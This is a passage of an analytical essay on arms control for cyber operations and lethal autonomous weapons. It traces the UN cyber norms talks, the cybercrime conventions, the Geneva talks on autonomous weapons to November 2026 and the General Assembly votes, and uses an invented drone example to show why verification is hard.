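Talks in the next group of experts, from 25 countries, broke down in June 2017 over how international law applies to cyberspace. Experts had agreed in 2013 that it applied, but had left much of the detail unsettled. The 2017 draft mentioned self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. Cuba's expert objected that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to believe they could act there without limits. Russia and China reportedly opposed the passages too.

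In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival bodies: an open-ended working group for all UN members, which Russia wanted, and another expert group, which the United States wanted. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. A second working group then met for almost five years and adopted its final report on 11 July 2025.

That report adds no new norms. It leaves a checklist for implementing the existing ones to a successor body for further discussion, and repeats that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A year earlier, all states had accepted a list of sectors that included energy, water and health, and El Salvador regretted that negotiators had deleted it. The most useful product of the talks is probably a directory of contact points, launched in May 2024 on a Russian proposal, which helps governments reach the right officials in other countries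 during an incident.

### A permanent forum

The successor, called the Global Mechanism, is the UN's first permanent body on the subject. It works by consensus and has two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping states build up their defences. Brazil, Egypt and others wanted a third group on international law but did not get it.

Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that at the opening session in March 2026, Russia disputed how the UN secretariat had handled the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. Russia, China, Iran and others then insisted that all members approve the leaders of the thematic groups by consensus, while the EU, Egypt, Japan and many others were content to let the chair appoint them. Most speakers, including India, wanted to concentrate on carrying out existing commitments.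 Only China stressed that developing the framework further was equally important. The session ended without settling the appointments or the agenda.

The first full session ran from 20 to 24 July. Russia again called for binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian association. The EU again backed the voluntary norms. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), delegates made 324 statements, and the secretariat announced at the closing meeting that India would pay for a website on cooperation and training. Russia used its right of reply to denounce Italy for mentioning attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. The agenda López read out cited the paragraph of an earlier report that Russia and Iran had asked for in March, so they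 seem to have won that small point.

States can also object to the participation of companies and civil society groups, and before the July session they did so in unprecedented numbers, according to a joint statement published by Global Partners Digital (2026). These objections raise a practical problem as well as one of fairness, because private companies own much of the infrastructure that the norms are supposed to protect and are often the first to discover an intrusion.

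The thematic groups hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. So far the Mechanism has produced procedural work and an offer of funding for a website. It has kept rival governments talking during a difficult period, but a binding limit would need the consent of the governments whose operations it restricted.

### Why limits are hard to check

Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in their "dead zone", where states need close inspection but cannot accept it.

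A cyber weapon is mainly code and knowledge of a software flaw. A state can destroy one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a memory stick. This would make a numerical limit on cyber weapons meaningless, whereas New START could limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads because a warhead is a physical object with a location.

Others can also copy a cyber weapon's code, so a state can lose control of the weapon while still having it. In April 2017 an anonymous group published hacking tools widely believed to come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within weeks North Korea had built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Russian military hackers used the same tool in the NotPetya attack that June.

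If states limited behaviour instead of counting weapons, they would have to distinguish spying from attack. Both begin when an intruder steals a password or exploits a flaw to get control of a machine, and someone who can read a control system's settings can often change them. Whoever finds the intruder can see that they have access but has to guess their purpose, which may change overnight.

The victim must also work out who the intruder is. Investigators compare code, rented servers, working hours and past habits, but a careful attacker can fake several of these. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces imitating North Korean hackers. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers with writing it. Good attribution also often depends on secret sources, such as a tap inside the attacker's network, and a government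 that publishes its proof may lose those sources.

Inspecting a cyber weapon could also make it useless, whereas counting missiles leaves them working. An inspector who sees how a cyber weapon enters its target can warn the target's owner, who can then repair the flaw. Managed access works at a chemical plant because the hosts can cover the secret parts and still show that the rest is harmless. It would not work for a weapon that relies on an unknown software flaw, because the flaw is what inspectors would need to see and what the hosts would need to hide.

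Under Coe and Vaynman's model, this problem looks serious. Cyber weapons are quick to develop once a team has the skills, so a state is more likely to cheat successfully before anyone notices, and outside intelligence detects little. A deal would therefore need very intrusive monitoring, which would itself disarm the inspected state. However, a hidden flaw loses its value if the software maker happens to fix it, so a state that cheats cannot count on keeping its advantage.

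### A worked example: banning intrusions into power grids

A ban on hacking power grids looks like a promising starting point for a treaty, because blackouts harm civilians and every state has a grid that could be attacked.

The negotiators would first need to define a power grid. Power stations and transmission lines are easy to include. A utility's billing computers are harder to classify, because intruders often enter through them and move on to the control systems. Home solar panels and the generator on a military base are also hard to classify. If each state decided what was critical, as the UN report allows, a government could claim protection for much of its economy.

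Next they would define an intrusion. A narrow ban would forbid only causing damage or a blackout, so states could keep access to each other's grids for years, ready to act. A broad ban would forbid all unauthorised access, so intelligence agencies would have to stop watching systems they now watch. In wartime, either ban would forbid a commander from switching off a power station by computer, even though the laws of war sometimes permit him to bomb one that supplies an army. He could reasonably object, since switching it off may be reversible.

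How easily a violation could be detected depends on how broad the ban is. In December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. A blackout is easy to notice, and an international team could examine the logs afterwards, much as OPCW laboratories analyse samples after an alleged gas attack. But the intruders had entered the companies' networks months earlier, and enforcing a broad ban would have meant finding them then. The victim would also have to show foreign investigators how its grid works, which some governments would refuse to do.

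Proving who carried out the attack would take longer. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but the American indictment that named individual officers came almost five years later, in the same case as the Olympics charges. A treaty body working by consensus would probably need evidence closer to the standard of the indictment than to that of Ukraine's early accusation.

Finally, the members would need a way to respond to violations. The victim could expel the intruder, publish an accusation or leave the treaty. It could also impose sanctions, but states can already do that today. It could hardly retaliate in kind, because a state can black out a rival's grid at short notice only if it already has access to it, and the broad ban would forbid getting that access. A state that obeyed the ban would therefore give up the most direct means of enforcing it.

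The narrow version is more workable and close to norm (f). Making that norm binding would not help anyone catch an attacker, but it could remove the loophole about international law and make a violation more embarrassing.

### What states did after endorsing the norms

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report containing the eleven norms. The attack on the Ukrainian power companies took place the same day. Russia denies responsibility. If the American charges are right, Russia acted against norm (f), which its own expert had helped to write.

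Governments have since used the norms mainly to accuse one another. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems on the KA-SAT satellite network, cutting off users in Ukraine and several EU countries. On 10 May the EU, Britain and the United States jointly blamed Russia, and the EU said the attack contradicted what all UN members expected of responsible states. Attribution has improved, taking eleven weeks rather than five years, but the accusation did not stop Russian operations.

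Volt Typhoon, the American name for a group of Chinese state hackers, is a harder test because it has not caused a known blackout. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries reported that the group had entered American communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. It used the administrators' own tools where it could, which left little for security software to detect. Because many of its targets had little intelligence value, the American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war.

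China's government calls Volt Typhoon an American invention, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre published three reports in 2024 arguing the same. The intrusions are well established, because the agencies' technical account is detailed and several governments endorsed it. The purpose of the intrusions is a reasonable inference. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting that the American side took as a tacit admission connected with Taiwan.

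Norm (f), as worded, may not forbid any of this. It covers activity that intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its use, and Volt Typhoon had apparently only prepared to do so. The gap is unlikely to be an accident, because other powers value the same kind of access. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, which President Trump denied. After American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have", but did not say what it was. China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA in October 2025 of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's standard time.

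Denials of cyber operations are weak evidence that the norms have force. They are sometimes taken as a sign that states are ashamed of breaking a norm, but states also deny ordinary spying, which no norm forbids, because admitting it would reveal their methods. A government calling off an attack on civilian infrastructure because of the norms would be better evidence, but such a decision would almost certainly stay secret.

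### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

One limit on cyber operations between rivals seemed to work for a time. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

The terms required little of the United States, which said that it did not steal secrets for its companies anyway. China gave up more, and Washington had been preparing sanctions in case it refused. American companies and intelligence agencies could watch for violations without inspectors. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had fallen steeply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It attributed the fall partly to American indictments and Xi's reorganisation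 of his armed forces.

The agreement did not last. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said that China had gone well beyond what it allowed, and the next month the Justice Department charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security with stealing from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had fewer threats left to make. The episode supports Egel and Vaynman's case for negotiating directly with an adversary, but it also suggests that such a bargain lasts only as long as the pressure that produced it.

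### Two treaties on cybercrime

States have found it easier to agree on rules about cybercrime than on rules about their own cyber operations. The Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, wrote the Budapest Convention of 2001 together with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to collect electronic evidence, and help one another's investigations. The convention does not limit armies or intelligence services. By June 2026 it had 82 parties, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

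Russia, China and India have not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia's main objection is to Article 32(b), which lets police in one member state obtain data stored in another without asking that other state's government, if someone with lawful authority over the data consents. Russia calls this a breach of sovereignty. India has complained that it had no part in the drafting, and China has long preferred a treaty negotiated at the UN.

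In 2017 Russia proposed a UN convention as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*. In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to begin work on it, with most Western governments against. Those governments joined the negotiations anyway, and the outcome favoured them. Russia, China, Iran and India wanted a long list of extra offences, including speech said to promote extremism, but Just Security reports that they failed and that the final text draws on Budapest's framework. The General Assembly adopted the new convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025.

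| | Budapest Convention (2001) | UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024, not in force) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Not signed |
| Russia | Outside | Signed October 2025 |
| China | Outside | Signed October 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Party | Signed October 2025 |
| France | Party | Signed October 2025 |
| India | Outside | Signed September 2026 |

The signing dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and its later updates. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries had signed by 4 December 2026, but only three had ratified. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. In late 2025 the research group Global Initiative said that reaching 40 "should not take long".

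The treaty's first three parties, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all rejected the clause that would let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Some governments promoted the treaty as a way to protect children, but Qatar also excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying that they conflicted with Islamic law and its national values.

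The two conventions offer a rare test of whether procedure keeps major powers out of treaties. Russia, China and India refused a treaty written by a mostly European group, but signed a fairly similar UN treaty that they had negotiated as equals. They had no veto in the UN negotiations, because the committee could decide by a two-thirds vote. Taking part seems to have mattered, but so did the content, since the UN treaty has no equivalent of the earlier treaty's Article 32(b). None of the three has ratified the UN treaty yet.

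### The American position and the human rights objections

The United States helped to negotiate the UN convention and did not oppose its adoption, but it did not sign in Hanoi and has not fully explained why. A State Department spokesperson said only that the United States "continues to review the treaty", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025). It can sign until 31 December 2026 and could still accede after that. It may need the convention less than others do, since the Budapest Convention already provides for cooperation with more than 80 countries.

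During the negotiations the United States had also joined a statement by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments, warning that the treaty could become a tool of repression at home and abroad, according to CEPA's *UN threatens internet freedom privacy and due process*. The most serious complaint is that members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence carrying at least four years in prison, whether or not the offender used a computer. Insulting the president would qualify in a country that punishes it with five years. Security researchers also fear prosecution, because they sometimes look for flaws in systems without permission.

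The convention states that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, and a state may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Given that right to refuse, FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), a memo from a hawkish Washington think tank, goes too far in warning that Russia could use the treaty to force American cooperation. But the safeguards have no effect when neither government wants to refuse. Two repressive states could exchange evidence about each other's dissidents and cite a UN treaty as their authority, though they could already do much the same under a bilateral agreement.

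The argument over content has reopened as governments consider a supplementary protocol that would add offences. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a Chinese proposal to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI, and a longer Russian list that includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content. Russia would also add a catch-all for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. These proposals would write the concerns of the 2011 code of conduct into criminal law.

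The EU wants any new offence to be narrow and specific to computers. Norway opposes adding crimes that technology does not materially change, and Britain would first ask whether the convention and other existing agreements leave a real gap. Other proposals, such as Brazil's on online violence against women and children, address harms that few people would dismiss. These may attract support for a protocol from governments with no interest in censorship. Negotiators meet in January 2027 to discuss the protocol. The convention must have 60 parties before they can consider adopting any protocol, so Russia and China need many more states to ratify it first and will presumably have to ratify it themselves.

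## Autonomous weapons: the Geneva talks from 2014 to 2026

Unlike a cyber weapon, an autonomous weapon can be measured and photographed by an inspector, but its software determines whether it needs a person's approval to attack. Militaries have owned such weapons for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can fire at incoming missiles without an order. Israel's Harpy, a drone that China and India both bought, circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. When governments began discussing limits in Geneva in 2014, some already owned weapons that those limits could take away.

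### Ten years of preparation

CCW members held informal talks before setting up a Group of Governmental Experts at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any member can send a delegation, and the group works by consensus.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether new weapons are lawful before adopting them. All six major powers accepted the principles, which did not require any state to give up a weapon.

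At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many members wanted to negotiate a treaty. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, and Russia and India saw no need for new law. Members could agree only to continue the expert talks for another year.

In 2023 members gave the group a more definite task, which the United Nations records as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a political declaration, so both camps could accept the phrase. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft, which delegates called the rolling text, and revised it as the talks went on. In September 2025, 42 states delivered a joint statement on the text (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 states supported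 it as a basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The talks moved slowly, judging by the group's successive tasks. In 2016 members asked the experts for recommendations on options, in 2021 for possible measures, in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for the instrument itself.

### Two tiers

Most proposals since about 2022 have had two tiers. The first prohibits some autonomous weapons. The second allows the rest but regulates how armies use them, for example by limiting the area a weapon may search for targets or how long it may stay active. Governments that would never accept a ban on all autonomous weapons can support this structure because it leaves missile defences like Phalanx legal.

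Governments and the ICRC disagree about which autonomous weapons the first tier should prohibit. The ICRC would prohibit those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and any that target people. Germany and France would prohibit weapons "completely" outside human control, in the words of a German foreign office statement quoted in HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. In March 2023 the United States, Britain and five other states proposed draft articles prohibiting weapons that existing law already forbids, such as ones designed to attack civilians.

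These versions would restrict armies to very different degrees. Few commanders want a weapon that nobody can control, so the Franco-German prohibition would rule out little that they want, and the 2023 draft articles would rule out even less. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would be a real sacrifice, since soldiers on foot are among the most common targets of drones in Ukraine. A government can therefore truthfully say it supports the two-tier approach without having agreed to give anything up.

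### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group's last session opened on 31 August 2026 with 30 hours of meeting time left. In den Bosch told delegates that their task was to agree on a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to adopt his draft "in either its current form or a stronger one". The members, who met behind closed doors until three in the morning on the last day, adopted a weaker version.

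The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapon and technology that can kill, and that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. This description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the moment of attack, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

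Delegates spent much of the session debating how general a human's choice of target could be. The final text uses the phrase "the specific group of targets", while Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC wanted "group of specific targets". A Korean peace campaigner who attended explains the difference in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*. Pakistan's delegate feared that an army could define a "specific group" by a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons. A machine that picked its own victims from that profile might then fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The campaigner gives the example of a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool, whom a drone could mistake for a match. The rejected wording would have kept such a drone under whatever rules states eventually write, though it would not have made the drone better at recognising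 farmers.

The second dispute was over the phrase "human judgment and control". The United States wanted "control" first, and Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea agreed. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply just by fitting a safety device. China, unusually, sided with Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil in favour of putting "judgment" first. The American order prevailed. Roughly in exchange, Ireland and Norway obtained a new sentence under which humans must judge which measures are legally required and carry them out, however they exercise control. This sentence probably matters more than the word order, because it gives commanders a duty to fulfil before they launch the weapon.

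The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed session, according to a Washington Post report retold by the Israeli news site ynet. They made the biggest cuts, removing a requirement that the weapons behave predictably and reliably, a clause on ethical considerations, and a requirement that a person approve military targets identified by an algorithm before any attack.

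In August the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the draft's four paragraphs of prohibitions. Afterwards it complained that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had only confirmed general principles. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the provisions that survived, states should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' excessive trust in the machine. The report adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, a point already in the 2019 principles.

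### A week without an agenda

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026. A dispute over observers had started the week before, when two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, on unexploded munitions and on mines, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole observer segment would stop. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, explains that the real target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and uses its time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the Russian terms "a prospective veto", and the United States also objected to them.

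Russia raised the same issue at the review conference and stopped the formal proceedings before noon on the first day, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. Campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons. That may be part of the reason, but the war itself is a sufficient explanation, since Russia has started similar disputes in CCW meetings every year since 2022, including meetings on other weapons. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, eventually let observers speak after all the members had finished and kept the debate off the UN's webcast, according to OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*.

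The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They could not review the existing protocols, which is the purpose of these conferences. They dropped the introductory part of their final declaration but did reach a decision on autonomous weapons.

### Four mandates

There were three proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a year of intensive negotiations on a new protocol. A draft mandate among the conference documents allowed two years. The United States wanted five years for a non-binding text. The dates below come from 日本時事新聞, and the totals are calculated from them.

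| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the members' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft mandate | New protocol | Draft to the members' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year, 30 in all |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year, 50 in all |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the members' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year, 20 in all |

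The two-year proposal had clear majority support early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how it lost ground. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon, the screen in the closed meeting showed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a "presumption of a protocol", but the presumption was then removed.

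At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both phrases, and its delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing them to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The conference closed shortly before five.

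Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the experts must develop an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to set out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those rules into practice. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and again in 2028.

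The change of verb lets Russia say in 2028 that it never accepted a treaty as the goal, although delegates can hardly write an instrument by consensus without negotiating. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may prove more serious, because those words would have committed the experts to two tiers. Thöni still expects the experts to sort out which weapons "can be prohibited" under existing law and which can only be regulated, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

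The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", Anews reports. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 task, but it provides fewer days of talks than any of the three proposals, including the American one.

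Løvold, who works for Lex International, blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was obstructing on purpose while the American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The result partly supports them, since the United States gave up three of its five years and its demand that the document be non-binding. But Russia's refusal also spared the United States from having to say whether it would have blocked a treaty mandate alone, as it nearly did with blinding lasers in early 1995.

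Treaty supporters could try one more CCW procedure. Under Article 8, a conference must meet to consider a new protocol if a majority of members agree to a proposal for one. The Stop Killer Robots coalition calculates that a majority is now 65 states, and it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the November conference. However, the article also requires states to adopt any new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, as Russia would certainly point out.

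### What the major powers want

The United States has opposed a treaty under administrations of both parties. In 2023 a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating one. In a working paper submitted on 4 November 2026, the United States argued that governments can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them well, that nobody has established a need for new legal limits, and that a treaty binding only some states would divide the world into different legal regimes.

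The point about civilians is a serious one, because a missile that can recognise a tank may be less likely to hit a bus than an unguided shell. But this is a reason to regulate such weapons rather than ban them all, as most treaty supporters already propose. The argument from speed is weaker, because the same paper allowed three years for a first version.

Israel also prefers to rely on existing law, and it has exported autonomous weapons for thirty years. Russia goes furthest, having told the UN in 2024 that it saw no convincing grounds for any new restriction on autonomous weapons or for adapting the laws of war to them. It has the least reason of any major power to accept limits now, because it is fighting a war in which jamming keeps cutting the link between drones and their pilots.

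Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. But it also says the laws of war are enough, and it favours a shared, non-binding account of good practice.

France's position is harder to classify, and news reports conflict. According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, the Guardian listed France and Germany among the powers resisting a binding law, while the American broadcaster NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for one. Both descriptions have some basis. France renounces weapons that are entirely outside human control but wants to keep what it calls lethal weapons "integrating autonomy". At the conference it promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The compromise texts of Friday night looked much like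 the French proposal. Germany told reporters that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but would consider other mandates that could win consensus.

India has called a binding instrument premature while states lack an agreed definition. Pakistan, which like India refused to give up landmines, has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013 and told the conference that its decision "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Pakistan may be sincere, but it also has reason to expect that India, with its much larger economy and technology industry, would win a race to build these weapons. Mines, by contrast, are cheap and help the weaker army. If Pakistan's generals reason this way, they are judging both weapons by how useful they would be to Pakistan.

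### How China can support a ban

In April 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. A Chinese working paper from the same month explains what it meant. A weapon belongs in the category only if it has five characteristics:

- It carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
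- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what humans expect.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall within the category, so a manufacturer can avoid it by leaving one out. A drone that hunts for vehicles by itself but obeys a recall signal falls outside the category, as does one that cannot be recalled but attacks only radars. Existing law already forbids weapons with the paper's fourth characteristic, and only a reckless army would buy a weapon with the third and fifth.

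In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the characteristics above, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time. The Chinese armed forces can develop swarms of armed drones as "acceptable" weapons without contradicting anything China's diplomats have said. A ban on only the "unacceptable" weapons would be extremely shallow, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

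China has also said that it favours a binding instrument once conditions have "matured". Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this a calculated ambiguity, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. In November 2026 China was reportedly open to a new protocol. It gives up nothing by taking this position while Russia and the United States resist. The position might still be useful to negotiators, because a government that has endorsed a ban in principle for eight years would find it awkward to reject a slightly broader one. Success would then depend on whether negotiators could persuade China to treat "cannot be stopped" and "learns by itself" as separate grounds for prohibition instead of conditions that must be met together.

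### The votes in New York

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, approves a draft in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Press reports often mix up the two results.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against) | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4 | In committee: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
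| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3 | In the full Assembly: Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6 | In the full Assembly: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | No result reported by 5 December | In committee: Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 committee vote is in a United Nations press release, Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded the 2024 votes by state, and the 2025 committee figures are from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support in the committee rose from 156 votes in 2025 to 163 in 2026. Comparing the 2026 committee total with the full Assembly's 164 votes in 2025 would wrongly suggest a decline. Much of the movement in the totals reflects attendance. In 2024, for example, five states whose votes were missing from the committee's total voted yes in the full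 Assembly.

The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025 and 2026. One explanation is that the text had become more demanding. The 2023 resolution stressed the problem's urgency and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A government that opposed a treaty could comfortably vote for that. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 one called on its members to negotiate.

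The other explanation for the American "no" is the change of president in January 2025. On 29 October 2026, the day the committee voted on autonomous weapons, the United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported. An administration willing to oppose that resolution would not need a reason specific to autonomous weapons to oppose this one. The Biden administration would probably have disliked the 2025 wording too, but it could have abstained, or voted for the resolution and explained its reservations. The change of administration therefore seems the better explanation, even though American policy on a treaty had hardly changed. Israel, which abstained in 2023 and 2024, switched to "no" at the same time as the United States.

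India moved the other way. It opposed the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024, and did not vote against it in 2025 or 2026, even though the 2023 text asked for less than the later ones. China abstained in 2023, 2024 and 2026.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained in the December 2024 vote. Three months later, the first four announced that they wanted to leave the landmine ban. A government that fears a Russian invasion has similar reasons to be cautious about restricting either weapon. By November 2026, however, European members of the CCW and Ukraine generally expressed support for a new protocol, or at least openness to one.

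### One drone, two programs

The following invented example shows what inspectors could do if states agreed to a rule that a person must approve every strike, like the one the experts deleted in September.

An army might have a small drone with a camera, a radio, a processor and an explosive charge. Its software comes in two versions, both of which search an area for armoured vehicles by comparing camera images with stored examples. When there is a match, version A sends the picture to an operator and waits for a decision, while version B attacks without waiting. The versions might differ by one line of code or a menu setting.

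States would disagree about whether version B is an autonomous weapon. It is one under the experts' description, unless "the armoured vehicles in that valley" counts as a specific group of targets that the commander has chosen. It isn't one under China's five conditions if the operator can recall it. The ICRC would allow it with restrictions, but would prohibit it if the stored examples also included pictures of soldiers.

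An inspector at the depot can weigh the charge, identify the camera and check whether the processor is powerful enough to run version B. On a modern drone it nearly always is, because version A needs the same processor to find the vehicles. The inspector can also put a drone in front of a dummy tank and disconnect the radio, and version A should then do nothing.

If the hosts cooperate, the inspector can also compute a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the program. A match with the fingerprint of a version the state has declared shows that this drone is running that version today. After the inspector leaves, technicians can install a different version on thousands of drones in minutes. The declared program might also contain a hidden instruction to stop asking for approval after a certain date. To rule that out, the inspector would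 have to read the code, which would reveal how the drone recognises tanks and therefore how to disguise them. The transparency-security trade-off is nearly as bad here as it is for cyber weapons.

Software also cannot show how carefully an operator considers each target. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, a request for approval arrives every 15 seconds on average. An operator who taps "approve" each time satisfies the rule, but the results may be much the same as with version B.

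The evidence is worse after an attack, because the drone has blown itself up and the crater looks the same whichever version it carried. Anews notes that public information is often not enough to establish how far humans were involved in a particular strike.

Militaries are strongly tempted to switch from radio-controlled drones to autonomous ones because radio-controlled drones stop working when the enemy jams the signal. Some Russian and Ukrainian drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a human in control, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

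Negotiators have several remedies, some of which the experts' report already mentions. None would let an outsider tell the two versions apart with certainty, so negotiators have to judge how much each would help.

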